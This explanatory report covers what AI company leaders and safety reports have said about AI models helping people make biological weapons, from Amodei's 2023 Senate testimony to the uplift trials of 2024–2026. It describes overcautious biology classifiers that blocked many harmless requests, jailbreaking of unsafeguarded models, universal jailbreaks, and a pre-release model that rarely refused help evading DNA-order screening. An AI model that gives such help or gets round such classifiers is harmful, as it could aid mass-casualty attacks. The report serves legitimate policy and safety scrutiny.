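# What AI company leaders and reports have said about AI and bioterrorism

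## Dario Amodei's warning to the Senate in 2023

Since 2023, the heads of leading AI companies have warned that AI models could help people make biological weapons. They argue that some people want to cause mass death but lack the expertise to do it with a disease, and that an AI model with expert knowledge of biology could provide that expertise. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, made this argument to the United States Senate in July 2023. Before co-founding Anthropic, he worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Quiroz (2026) later reported, in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, that the heads of all three companies had warned Congress together.

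In the debate over AI and bioterrorism, uplift means how much better someone does at a task with an AI model than with the resources they already had, such as the internet. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. A novice is a person with little or no laboratory training, and a wet lab is a laboratory where people handle biological material. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and seldom write down. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives as examples the faint visual cues that show how a reaction is going and the unwritten steps of a procedure. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots, and one of the main points in dispute is whether they can pass on tacit knowledge.

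### The testimony

Amodei testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 25 July 2023, alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, divided the risks of AI into short-term, medium-term and long-term. The short-term risks were bias, breaches of privacy and misinformation, which were already present or imminent. The medium-term risk was that in two to three years, AI systems might become good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". The long-term risks came from highly autonomous systems and included a threat to humanity as a whole. He asked the senators to focus most on the medium term because he considered the long-term risks real but too abstract and distant to make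 policy for directly.

His evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. The researchers started from the premise that certain steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and they examined whether AI models could supply some of the harder steps. Amodei reported that the models of 2023 could supply some, "but incompletely and unreliably".

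Amodei then said that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to fill in "all the missing pieces" without appropriate guardrails. He said this could greatly widen the range of people with the technical capability for a large-scale attack. Two to three years from the hearing meant July 2025 to July 2026.

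The condition about guardrails makes the forecast a claim about what models could do without protections, so a protected chatbot's refusal to help is not evidence against it. The relevant evidence is how models perform with the protections off, and few besides the companies and the testers they choose can measure that for the leading commercial models.

At the hearing, Amodei did not always make his forecast conditional on a lack of guardrails. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he gave the forecast in his opening statement without mentioning them. Later, answering a question about countermeasures, he described the biological risks as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", which is stronger than "a substantial risk". Near the end, he told the senators to aim at 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". He also restated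 the condition more loosely, saying that without something to restrain what people can do with AI systems, "we're going to have a really bad time".

### What the study could support

Amodei said he would describe the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail", and offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted more. He said Anthropic had already briefed government officials and private research institutes, and that all of them found the results "disquieting". The public therefore learned very little about the results beyond how some unnamed people had reacted to them.

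A day later the company published a somewhat fuller account. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours of red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, with top biosecurity experts. The experts used a version of the model without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to the public one, and learned to "jailbreak" it, or get round its training to refuse. They found that the model sometimes produced accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level, rarely in most of the areas they studied and more often in others. Larger models did better. Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with the internet alone, and could make some previously impossible tasks possible. It called both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

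Anthropic gave no scores and did not name the areas because it said the details were highly sensitive. This is a fair reason, since a list of the steps a model handles well would help an attacker, but the missing details left outsiders unable to check the finding.

The 2023 study also did not measure uplift, which is how much a model speeds up harmful work compared with a search engine. Anthropic listed that measurement among its future experiments. In the study, experts probed what a model could be made to produce. They were the right people to judge whether an answer was accurate, but they also knew what to ask for and which answers to throw away, as a novice would not. Anthropic and its advisers therefore relied on their own judgement in concluding that a novice could use the expert knowledge a model produced. Later trials tested whether novices could, using real participants.

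### The extrapolation

Amodei based the two-to-three-year figure on the general pace of AI progress. He wrote that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling about every year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of between 6 and 20 times a year, which comes to about 30 times over two years at the slow rate and 8,000 times over three years at the fast one. Amodei had helped document the trend of smooth improvement while at OpenAI in 2018 and had watched it hold since.

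Even if all of that is right, the product measures what goes into a model. Predicting that a model will fill in "all the missing pieces" also requires knowing how those inputs affect the number of hard steps it gets right, and Amodei said nothing about this in public beyond remarking that larger models did better. The shape of that relation matters because, as Anthropic pointed out, causing harm usually requires stringing together many accurate pieces of information. In an imaginary process of ten independent steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time gets the whole process right about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 90%. By this reasoning, "incompletely and unreliably" was a large reservation in 2023, but it could have vanished quickly, or lasted for years if one or two steps stayed hard.

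The larger gap is between knowledge and capability. The missing pieces in the study were knowledge, but Amodei drew a conclusion about who would have "the technical capability to conduct a large-scale biological attack". A person with written instructions for every step must still do the work by hand, obtain the materials, and be motivated enough to persist for months. Anthropic later said that written tests do not capture tacit knowledge, access to materials or persistence. It also argued that materials have been getting easier to obtain, with cheaper made-to-order DNA and standardized laboratory kits. That may well be true, but it is a separate argument with its own evidence, unrelated to growth in computing power.

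### What Amodei asked for

Amodei ended his testimony with three requests. First, he wanted the United States to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on company servers, which thieves could copy. This would include requiring companies like his own to meet strict cybersecurity standards. Second, he wanted a law requiring every new model to pass safety tests during training and before release, with priority given to national security risks such as biology. He conceded that such a rule might slow AI development substantially, and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome". Third, he asked for public funding for the science of measurement, which he thought was far too immature to support the tests he was proposing. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, oversee it.

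He also raised open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to download and alter. In writing he said only that bad actors could repurpose such models if powerful enough ones became available. Under questioning he was more careful, saying that the risks from the open models released so far were "relatively limited" and that small and medium ones might well do more good than harm. He worried about where the scaling of open models was heading. A company that runs its own model can watch how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do, but it can do none of this once the model is on other people's computers. His forecast allowed that guardrails could avert the danger, but anyone with a downloaded copy can try to remove them.

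### How the warning went down

The chair, Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, accepted the warning. In his opening remarks he told the witnesses that "a number of you" had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and added that the time might be shorter. The senior Republican, Josh Hawley, also wanted Congress to act, though his main worry was the power of large companies. He pressed Amodei on Google's stake in Anthropic, and Amodei agreed that Google had paid about $300 million for at least a tenth of the company.

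The press remembered the hearing for bioweapons, but the senators asked little about them. The first round of questions was about elections, Google, deepfakes, scams, privacy and music royalties. When Senator Richard Blumenthal returned to biology, he spoke of a superhuman AI that might develop a pandemic virus "on its own", which is a different danger from a person using a chatbot. In his most pointed question, late in the hearing, he said that Anthropic had used world-class experts for its tests while another company had apparently used graduate students, and asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed with the general idea. The news release from Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, opens its account of the questioning with election security.

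Neither of the other witnesses challenged the two-to-three-year figure. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, agreed that AI was lowering barriers for non-experts, including barriers to bioweapons, and cited a case in which non-experts had gotten OpenAI's GPT-4 to give advice on pandemic-grade pathogens. His own timeline was for human-level AI, which he put anywhere from a few years to a couple of decades away. Russell proposed that regulators force companies to recall any system that breaks set rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons.

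Press coverage dropped some of Amodei's hedging. Reuters's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (Bartz, 2023) quoted his statement that AI tools could fill in some of the steps, but left out the qualifier that followed, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". It did say that AI could not yet help build a biological weapon. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) combined the warning with the prospect of AI overtaking human intelligence. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* gave the timeframe as "in as little as two years", and also included sceptics' point that hype about AI's power could help companies sell it.

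### The restatement of 2026

Amodei returned to the subject at length in an essay published on 26 January 2026, about halfway through the forecast window. Fortune (2026) remarked that he had been giving the bioweapons warning for years, but the essay adds an account of who the attacker would be.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and he suspects that the two seldom occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a career and a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill many people usually lacks the discipline and the skill. AI would break this pattern by raising the loner to the level of the trained virologist. In a note, Amodei addresses the objection that many known terrorists were fairly well educated. He replies that if attacks are hard, those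 who succeed will be the able ones, whatever the pattern among people who would like to try. This reply is logically sound, but it also means that we can't learn from the record of past attacks how many unskilled people would attack if they had the means, and his case depends on that number.

The essay addresses hands-on work and materials, which the 2023 extrapolation had left out. Amodei is now concerned that a model could walk an average person through a long process over weeks or months and help when something goes wrong, much as technical support does with a computer. (Unlike a caller who can read out an error message, a novice in a laboratory may not know which detail to report.) He also cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and he supports compulsory screening of DNA orders.

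He also writes that, as of mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements showed that models might already be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, which led the company to release its newer models under stronger protections. He hedges this estimate with "may" and "perhaps", and doesn't define success or say how likely it was to begin with. The starting likelihood matters for policy, because tripling a 1% chance gives 3%, while tripling a 30% chance gives 90%. Elsewhere in the essay, he judges that models without safeguards are "likely now approaching the point" where they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but not a biology degree, through the whole process.

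Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could use a model this way may not do it. A biological attack may infect the attacker, is hard to aim, and takes months of patience that most disturbed people lack. He accepts this but calls it "very flimsy protection", since motives change and ideological terrorists have shown plenty of patience. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as the means become widely available. But over a few years, with millions of people having access, he sees a serious risk of a major attack that could kill millions, though he gives no probability.

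## Anthropic's and OpenAI's stronger protections in 2025

Less than two months after Amodei's testimony, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary promises about how it would handle more dangerous models. For each danger, the company sets a capability threshold in advance, tests new models against it, and commits to certain protections if a model reaches it. OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it could no longer rule out that its newest model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. Four weeks later, in June, OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to cross its own biological threshold.

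Showing that a model is below a threshold is much easier than showing that it is above one. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report of test results released with the model, Anthropic distinguished "rule-out" tests from "rule-in" tests. A rule-out test sets a fairly low bar. A model that fails it can't be much help to an attacker, but one that passes may still be little help in practice. Finding out requires a rule-in test, which is harder to run and usually needs human participants, so a model can pass the rule-out tests before anyone has finished the rule-in tests. When Anthropic announced the new protections, it explained that its policy requires them for any model it has not shown to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

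### The case of Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had never used before. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets the threshold for them at a model that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in making, acquiring or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so the person might have no training in biology.

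Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 had this ability. It wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed ASL-3, and that it might drop the protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had already decided to put its next most advanced model under stronger protections, even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were required and to start finding faults in them. The activation is therefore weak evidence about what Opus 4 could do, and the test results matter more.

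In the most direct test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. The control group averaged 25%, people using Claude Sonnet 4 (a less capable model released the same day) averaged 42%, and people using Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calculated uplift as the ratio to the control group's score, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The figure for Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53. All participants made critical errors.

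Anthropic had decided that an uplift ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 scored 2.53, but Anthropic judged that too close to 2.8 to rule out ASL-3. That seems right with groups this small. The control group's average was 25%, with a margin of 13 points either way, and if it had been 22%, the ratio would have been about 2.9.

The upper line is harder to make sense of. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that five times the control group's 25% is 125%. No model could have reached that line if 100% was the maximum score. Anthropic published neither the range of scores nor the list that Deloitte graded against. It also gave an alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term.

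The ratio compares grades for written plans, not chances of success. A plan that scores two and a half times as well is no more likely to work if it still contains one fatal mistake. Amodei's later estimate of a doubling or tripling may draw on this trial, since 2.53 falls in that range. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into the real world and that it relied on a probabilistic model to estimate this. The system card does not include that model, so outsiders cannot see how Anthropic gets from the test result to a real-world estimate.

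The other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Result that would concern Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long computer tasks on acquiring a virus | Above 0.80 (below 0.50 rules a model out) | 0.83 and 0.72 |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the expert average |
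| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A viable design that evades several screening methods | No design both viable and evasive |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

On the weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them, although Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. The virology questions no longer distinguished between models, because Sonnet 3.7 had already outscored the experts on those too. The most worrying result is the score of 0.83, which is above the threshold for ruling a model in. But both scores on the long tasks count only a model's best result in five attempts, and a novice might not be able to tell which of the five answers was best. Anthropic made the same point about a different test, for which it preferred the average.

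Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process but also made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed "qualitatively differently" from any they had tested before. Nearly all of this evidence concerns biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own. A US government agency handled the nuclear ones, and Anthropic does not publish their results.

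Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, used stronger words in an interview with TIME. Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Kaplan said a person could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". The official documents contain no such example, and Anthropic wrote that it was withholding the threats it had prioritised so as not to encourage anyone to try. Kaplan added the official caveat in the same interview, saying "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Both statements are consistent with the evidence, but a reader who saw only the first would think Anthropic had found much more than it had.

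### What the protections do

The main protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' messages and Claude's replies and block a narrow class of harmful material. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless requests. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covers all four kinds of weapon. Kaplan told TIME that the company was trying to block only the most destructive biological weapons, such as those that could cause a pandemic.

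Anthropic's advisers told it that AI would mostly help through long processes with many exchanges. The company therefore concentrated on stopping "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get around the safeguards whatever the question, and did not design its classifiers to keep single facts from getting out. If a filter caught only half of all dangerous questions, at random, someone who needed 20 answers would get every question past it about once in a million tries. With a universal jailbreak, the same method would get all 20 through.

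Anthropic also runs slower monitoring after the fact, pays researchers who report jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch for jailbreaks circulating online. By the release, Anthropic had learned of one universal jailbreak through the reward scheme. It patched the jailbreak and paid the finder $25,000. Vetted organisations can apply for exemptions from some of the blocking.

These protections don't help if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and runs it elsewhere. Anthropic therefore protected the weights with more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must authorise access, and outgoing data is limited. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under these limits and might be noticed. Anthropic designed the controls to protect against criminals and other non-state groups, and still considered itself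 vulnerable to attacks by states.

### OpenAI's announcement of June 2025

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) states that the company expected its upcoming models to reach High capability. A model at that level could give "meaningful assistance" to novices who have some basic training in the field and want to make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI's novice has some relevant training, whereas Anthropic's may have a degree in another field. Neither OpenAI's "meaningful" nor Anthropic's "significantly" is defined with a number. The two thresholds address much the same worry, but a model could reach one without reaching the other.

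OpenAI said its current models, including o3, were still below High. It conceded that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and that access to laboratories and materials remained a barrier, though not an absolute one. But it said it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before settling on safeguards. It promised not to release a High model until it was confident it had sufficiently reduced the risk.

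Most of OpenAI's measures resembled Anthropic's: automated monitors that block unsafe answers, human review, and security around the model weights. OpenAI also described how it would handle questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as those about virology experiments. Its models would give the general public high-level explanations useful to an expert but leave out the detail a novice would need. This approach is sensible, although it also withholds practical detail from legitimate researchers. OpenAI said it was developing a way to give vetted institutions fuller access. To test the safeguards, it paired specialists in breaking AI systems, who often can't judge how harmful an answer is, with biologists, who don't know how to get a model to give a harmful one. It suspends the accounts of people it catches misusing its models and may report the worst cases to the police.

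In an interview quoted in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the world was not yet at the point of AI creating completely unknown threats, and that OpenAI was more worried about people "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with". He expected some successors of o3 to reach High. He also said that safeguards that stopped 99% of harmful uses would not be enough, and that "we basically need, like, near perfection". A month earlier, Kaplan had declined to claim that Anthropic's defences were perfect, saying only that the company had made them very difficult to get around.

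Google DeepMind, the third leading developer, also tests its models for biological risk, but with less detail in public. Ho and Berg found that about 80% of its published biology tests were automatically graded question sets, against about 50% at OpenAI and 40% at Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven companies from July 2025, lists a trial with human participants only for Anthropic. (It seems to count recent models only, since OpenAI had run such a study on GPT-4 and Meta on Llama 3.)

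### What followed

OpenAI's forecast came true within about a month, by the company's own assessment. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. *ChatGPT agent*, the product's system card, says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give a novice meaningful help. Both companies therefore first applied their stronger protections as a precaution, without having shown that a model had reached the threshold requiring them.

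OpenAI then applied the label to more products. TokenFeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern* reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of OpenAI's quick-response models to get the High label in biology. OpenAI also has a higher threshold, called Critical. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, announced that GPT-6 Astra had become the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological capabilities. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several new exploratory tests, including one of whether the model can predict the results of unpublished experiments and a simulation of laboratory work on harmless organisms. These exploratory tests measure help with research, well beyond what a novice copying a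 known method would need.

The biosecurity group SecureBio tested the same model before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biology and no "distinct step change". It also found that, with the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with full protections had refused them throughout.

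Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, says Claude Opus 4.6 has "high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge", and the company kept the model under ASL-3. With its protections in place, Anthropic rated the overall risk of people using its models to make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". This rating does not withdraw the 2025 warning, which was about what a model could do without those protections.

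Anthropic has since divided its threshold in two. A model with "CB-1" capabilities can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, which is close to the old ASL-3 threshold. A model with "CB-2" capabilities could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the version of its top model for approved users, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same judgment about the successor, Mythos 5.1, placing it at CB-1 and short of CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's doubts in May 2025 were about people with a science degree, but by mid-2026 they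 were about expert teams.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 version of the policy, notes that Anthropic commits to keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The company sells its strongest model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

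Those safeguards also hinder ordinary scientists. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Fable 5 by about 85% because too many of the blocked requests were harmless, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It continued to block work such as virology and toxicology. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic warned that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. In September, the company said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

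### Companies as judges of their own models

Ho and Berg concluded that the companies' tests did not provide strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but did make it plausible. They therefore thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3 in 2025. This is a reasonable way to judge a precaution, because unnecessary protections use some computing power and annoy some biologists, which is far less harmful than lacking protections if the worry turns out to be right.

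They were less happy about how much readers had to take on trust. Some secrecy is legitimate, but they saw no danger in publishing details such as the range of possible scores in the planning trial. They also noted that companies have a reason to test or report too little, since a finding of danger brings extra work and restrictions. They had more confidence in outside testers.

Perrigo reported a broader objection that the policies are voluntary, the company itself decides whether it has complied, and it faces no penalty for breaking a promise except perhaps damage to its reputation. The Opus 4 decision shows how much room for judgement this leaves. Anthropic chose caution even though the score was within its own threshold, but a company in more of a hurry could use the same discretion to dismiss a score that was not.

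Companies can also change their own thresholds. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would give warning of it. When it released Opus 4, its policy described the ASL-4 thresholds in general terms but did not include those detailed tests. The system card ruled out ASL-4 for the model while describing the company's work on ASL-4 threats as "still preliminary". Anthropic answered that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the original scheme, and that every change needs the approval of its board, in consultation with a trust set up to hold the company to account. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, was the ninth version since 2023. According to Anthropic, the May 2026 version revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat better. The change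 may well be an improvement, but Anthropic made it in the same months that it was finding it harder to place its models below that threshold.

Anthropic's main defence is that its policy starts a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build the best safety systems. It also argues that the policy gives it a commercial reason to finish protections on time, because it can't release its next model without them. Perrigo granted that the policy was one of the few constraints on any AI company, since there was no federal law on advanced AI, and that Anthropic had so far kept to it.

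Since April 2026, Anthropic's trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public case for placing that model below CB-2 and called for third parties to run evaluations themselves rather than only review the company's evidence.

The August 2026 *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) said that Anthropic had left its biological-weapons classifiers off for 11 months in one part of its operations, affecting 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models. It also said that Anthropic had downgraded its February verdict. The public learned of the lapse because Anthropic disclosed it under a policy that no law required it to adopt.

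## Do the studies support the warnings?

On 31 January 2024, six months after Amodei's testimony, OpenAI published what it believed was the largest experiment so far on whether a chatbot gives people better access to information about making biological weapons. The experiment used GPT-4, which is long out of date, but later researchers have had the same problems with design and statistics.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of making and releasing a biological weapon, in a session of up to five hours. Outside specialists marked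 the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it. The difference for students was 0.25 points. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it ran. The company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

The experts may have gained more than the students because they knew what to ask or because they had a less restricted model, and it is hard to tell which. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its refusals. OpenAI did not test novices with an unrestricted model, which is the combination at the centre of Amodei's warning.

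OpenAI also acknowledged that, with so few participants, the experiment could detect only very large effects, and that it measured access to information and involved no laboratory work. Participants found dangerous information online more easily than OpenAI had expected, with step-by-step methods "just a quick internet search away". Since bioterrorism is still rare, OpenAI thought the bottleneck was more likely to be laboratory access or expertise.

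### The quarrel over the statistics

Someone who runs 20 tests at the usual 5% level will get one "significant" result by chance, on average. The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups of people. If it counted every combination as a test, there were 50 tests, and each result would have had to reach the 0.1% level to count as significant.

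Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that this was the wrong test. The correction is meant for studies in which a researcher tries many comparisons and reports whichever one works. OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, which was whether people do better with the model. Marcus thought the correction had hidden a real effect, probably by accident, and that the results should leave readers "more worried than comforted".

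OpenAI partly supports Marcus in a footnote, conceding that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so made no correction. It doesn't give the p-value or specify whether this holds for the experts, the students or both. Marcus is right that one question needs only one test, but the test has to be chosen before anyone sees the data, and OpenAI did not report having chosen total accuracy in advance. OpenAI also acknowledged that significance tests are designed to avoid false alarms, while in this field a missed danger could do far more harm.

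Marcus's other arguments are weaker. OpenAI had treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a reason for concern, and on one task 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached it, compared with 1 of the 25 without. Marcus suggested that GPT-4 made experts four times more likely to succeed. But if GPT-4 made no difference and the same five experts would have reached 8 anyway, randomly splitting all 50 into two equal groups would put at least four of the five in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time (one-sided Fisher exact test). The result is therefore compatible with both a large effect and no effect.

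He also observed that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and that five coin tosses all come up tails only 1 time in 32. The 1 in 32 figure applies only if the five results are independent, but the same people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better biologists, it would tend to do better on every task.

### The evidence up to 2024

RAND, a research institute, had also found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI models from the summer of 2023 (p = 0.64). Its study involved 45 people in 15 teams. This account comes from summaries in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026).

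In a 2025 conference review, Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concern about AI and biological weapons. They called the research "nascent, often speculative in nature" and listed four experiments with chatbots. One had no comparison group that used only the internet. Two others, by RAND and OpenAI, found nothing significant. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but gave too little detail for anyone to judge the result. Three of the four experiments involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific.

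That was a fair verdict on the models of 2023 and early 2024, although small experiments that find no significant effect are weak evidence that there is none. The reviewers also complained that nobody had studied how information from a chatbot affects the later, physical steps of an attack. Researchers have since tested much stronger models, and one group has studied novices in a laboratory.

### Stronger models on written tests

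In spring 2025, SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong. SecureBio designed the questions to stump expert virologists with internet access. Test-takers must pick every correct statement from a list. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models.

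The result was surprising because the questions were meant to test tacit knowledge. SecureBio's Jasper Götting suggested in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people may call this knowledge tacit only because, unlike a model, they can't retain so many scattered facts without years of experience to connect them.

Still, the test measures what a model knows about virology and leaves out openly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, therefore treats a score as a sign of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack. Each question also comes from an expert who has already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms, which a novice might not be able to do.

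Novices working at a computer can get much of this knowledge from an AI model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. ("Dual-use" research can be used for good or harm, and "in silico" means done on a computer.) On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% when they also had AI models. Experts without AI scored 22.2%.

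Novices with AI were reportedly 4.16 times as accurate across all the tasks, but this figure appears to be an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference somewhat. Their adjusted accuracy was just over 17%, compared with about 5% without AI, which is roughly three and a half times as high. That is still a large effect, much larger than any OpenAI saw with GPT-4. However, the sample was small, and only ten people, none with a scientific background, did the written and multiple-choice tasks. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not making full use of them.

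In the one set of problems where AI made no clear difference, the researchers had given the participants the key scientific paper at the outset. They suspect that this removed the hardest part, which was finding it. (Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected that set.)

Studies in which people plan an attack come closer to the real worry, but their results conflict. In Anthropic's acquisition trial, Opus 4 raised the scores of written plans about two and a half times. Gupta and colleagues, in a study for Amazon published in July 2026, had 527 non-experts plan attacks with four types of weapon, some using only the internet and some using an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them, and found no "material uplift" in biology. The study set a high bar for that label, requiring a statistically significant improvement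 of at least a tenth of the scale, both for people planning from scratch and for people revising an earlier plan. The two trials also used different models, tasks and marking, so their results can both be accurate for what each measured. Reflection's November 2026 report includes a small planning test that found no significant result.

Nobody carried out any of these plans, so an expert's estimate of a plan's chance of success is a forecast that no one can check.

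### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit research group. Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is not known to cause disease. Staff told the participants what to achieve but not how to do it.

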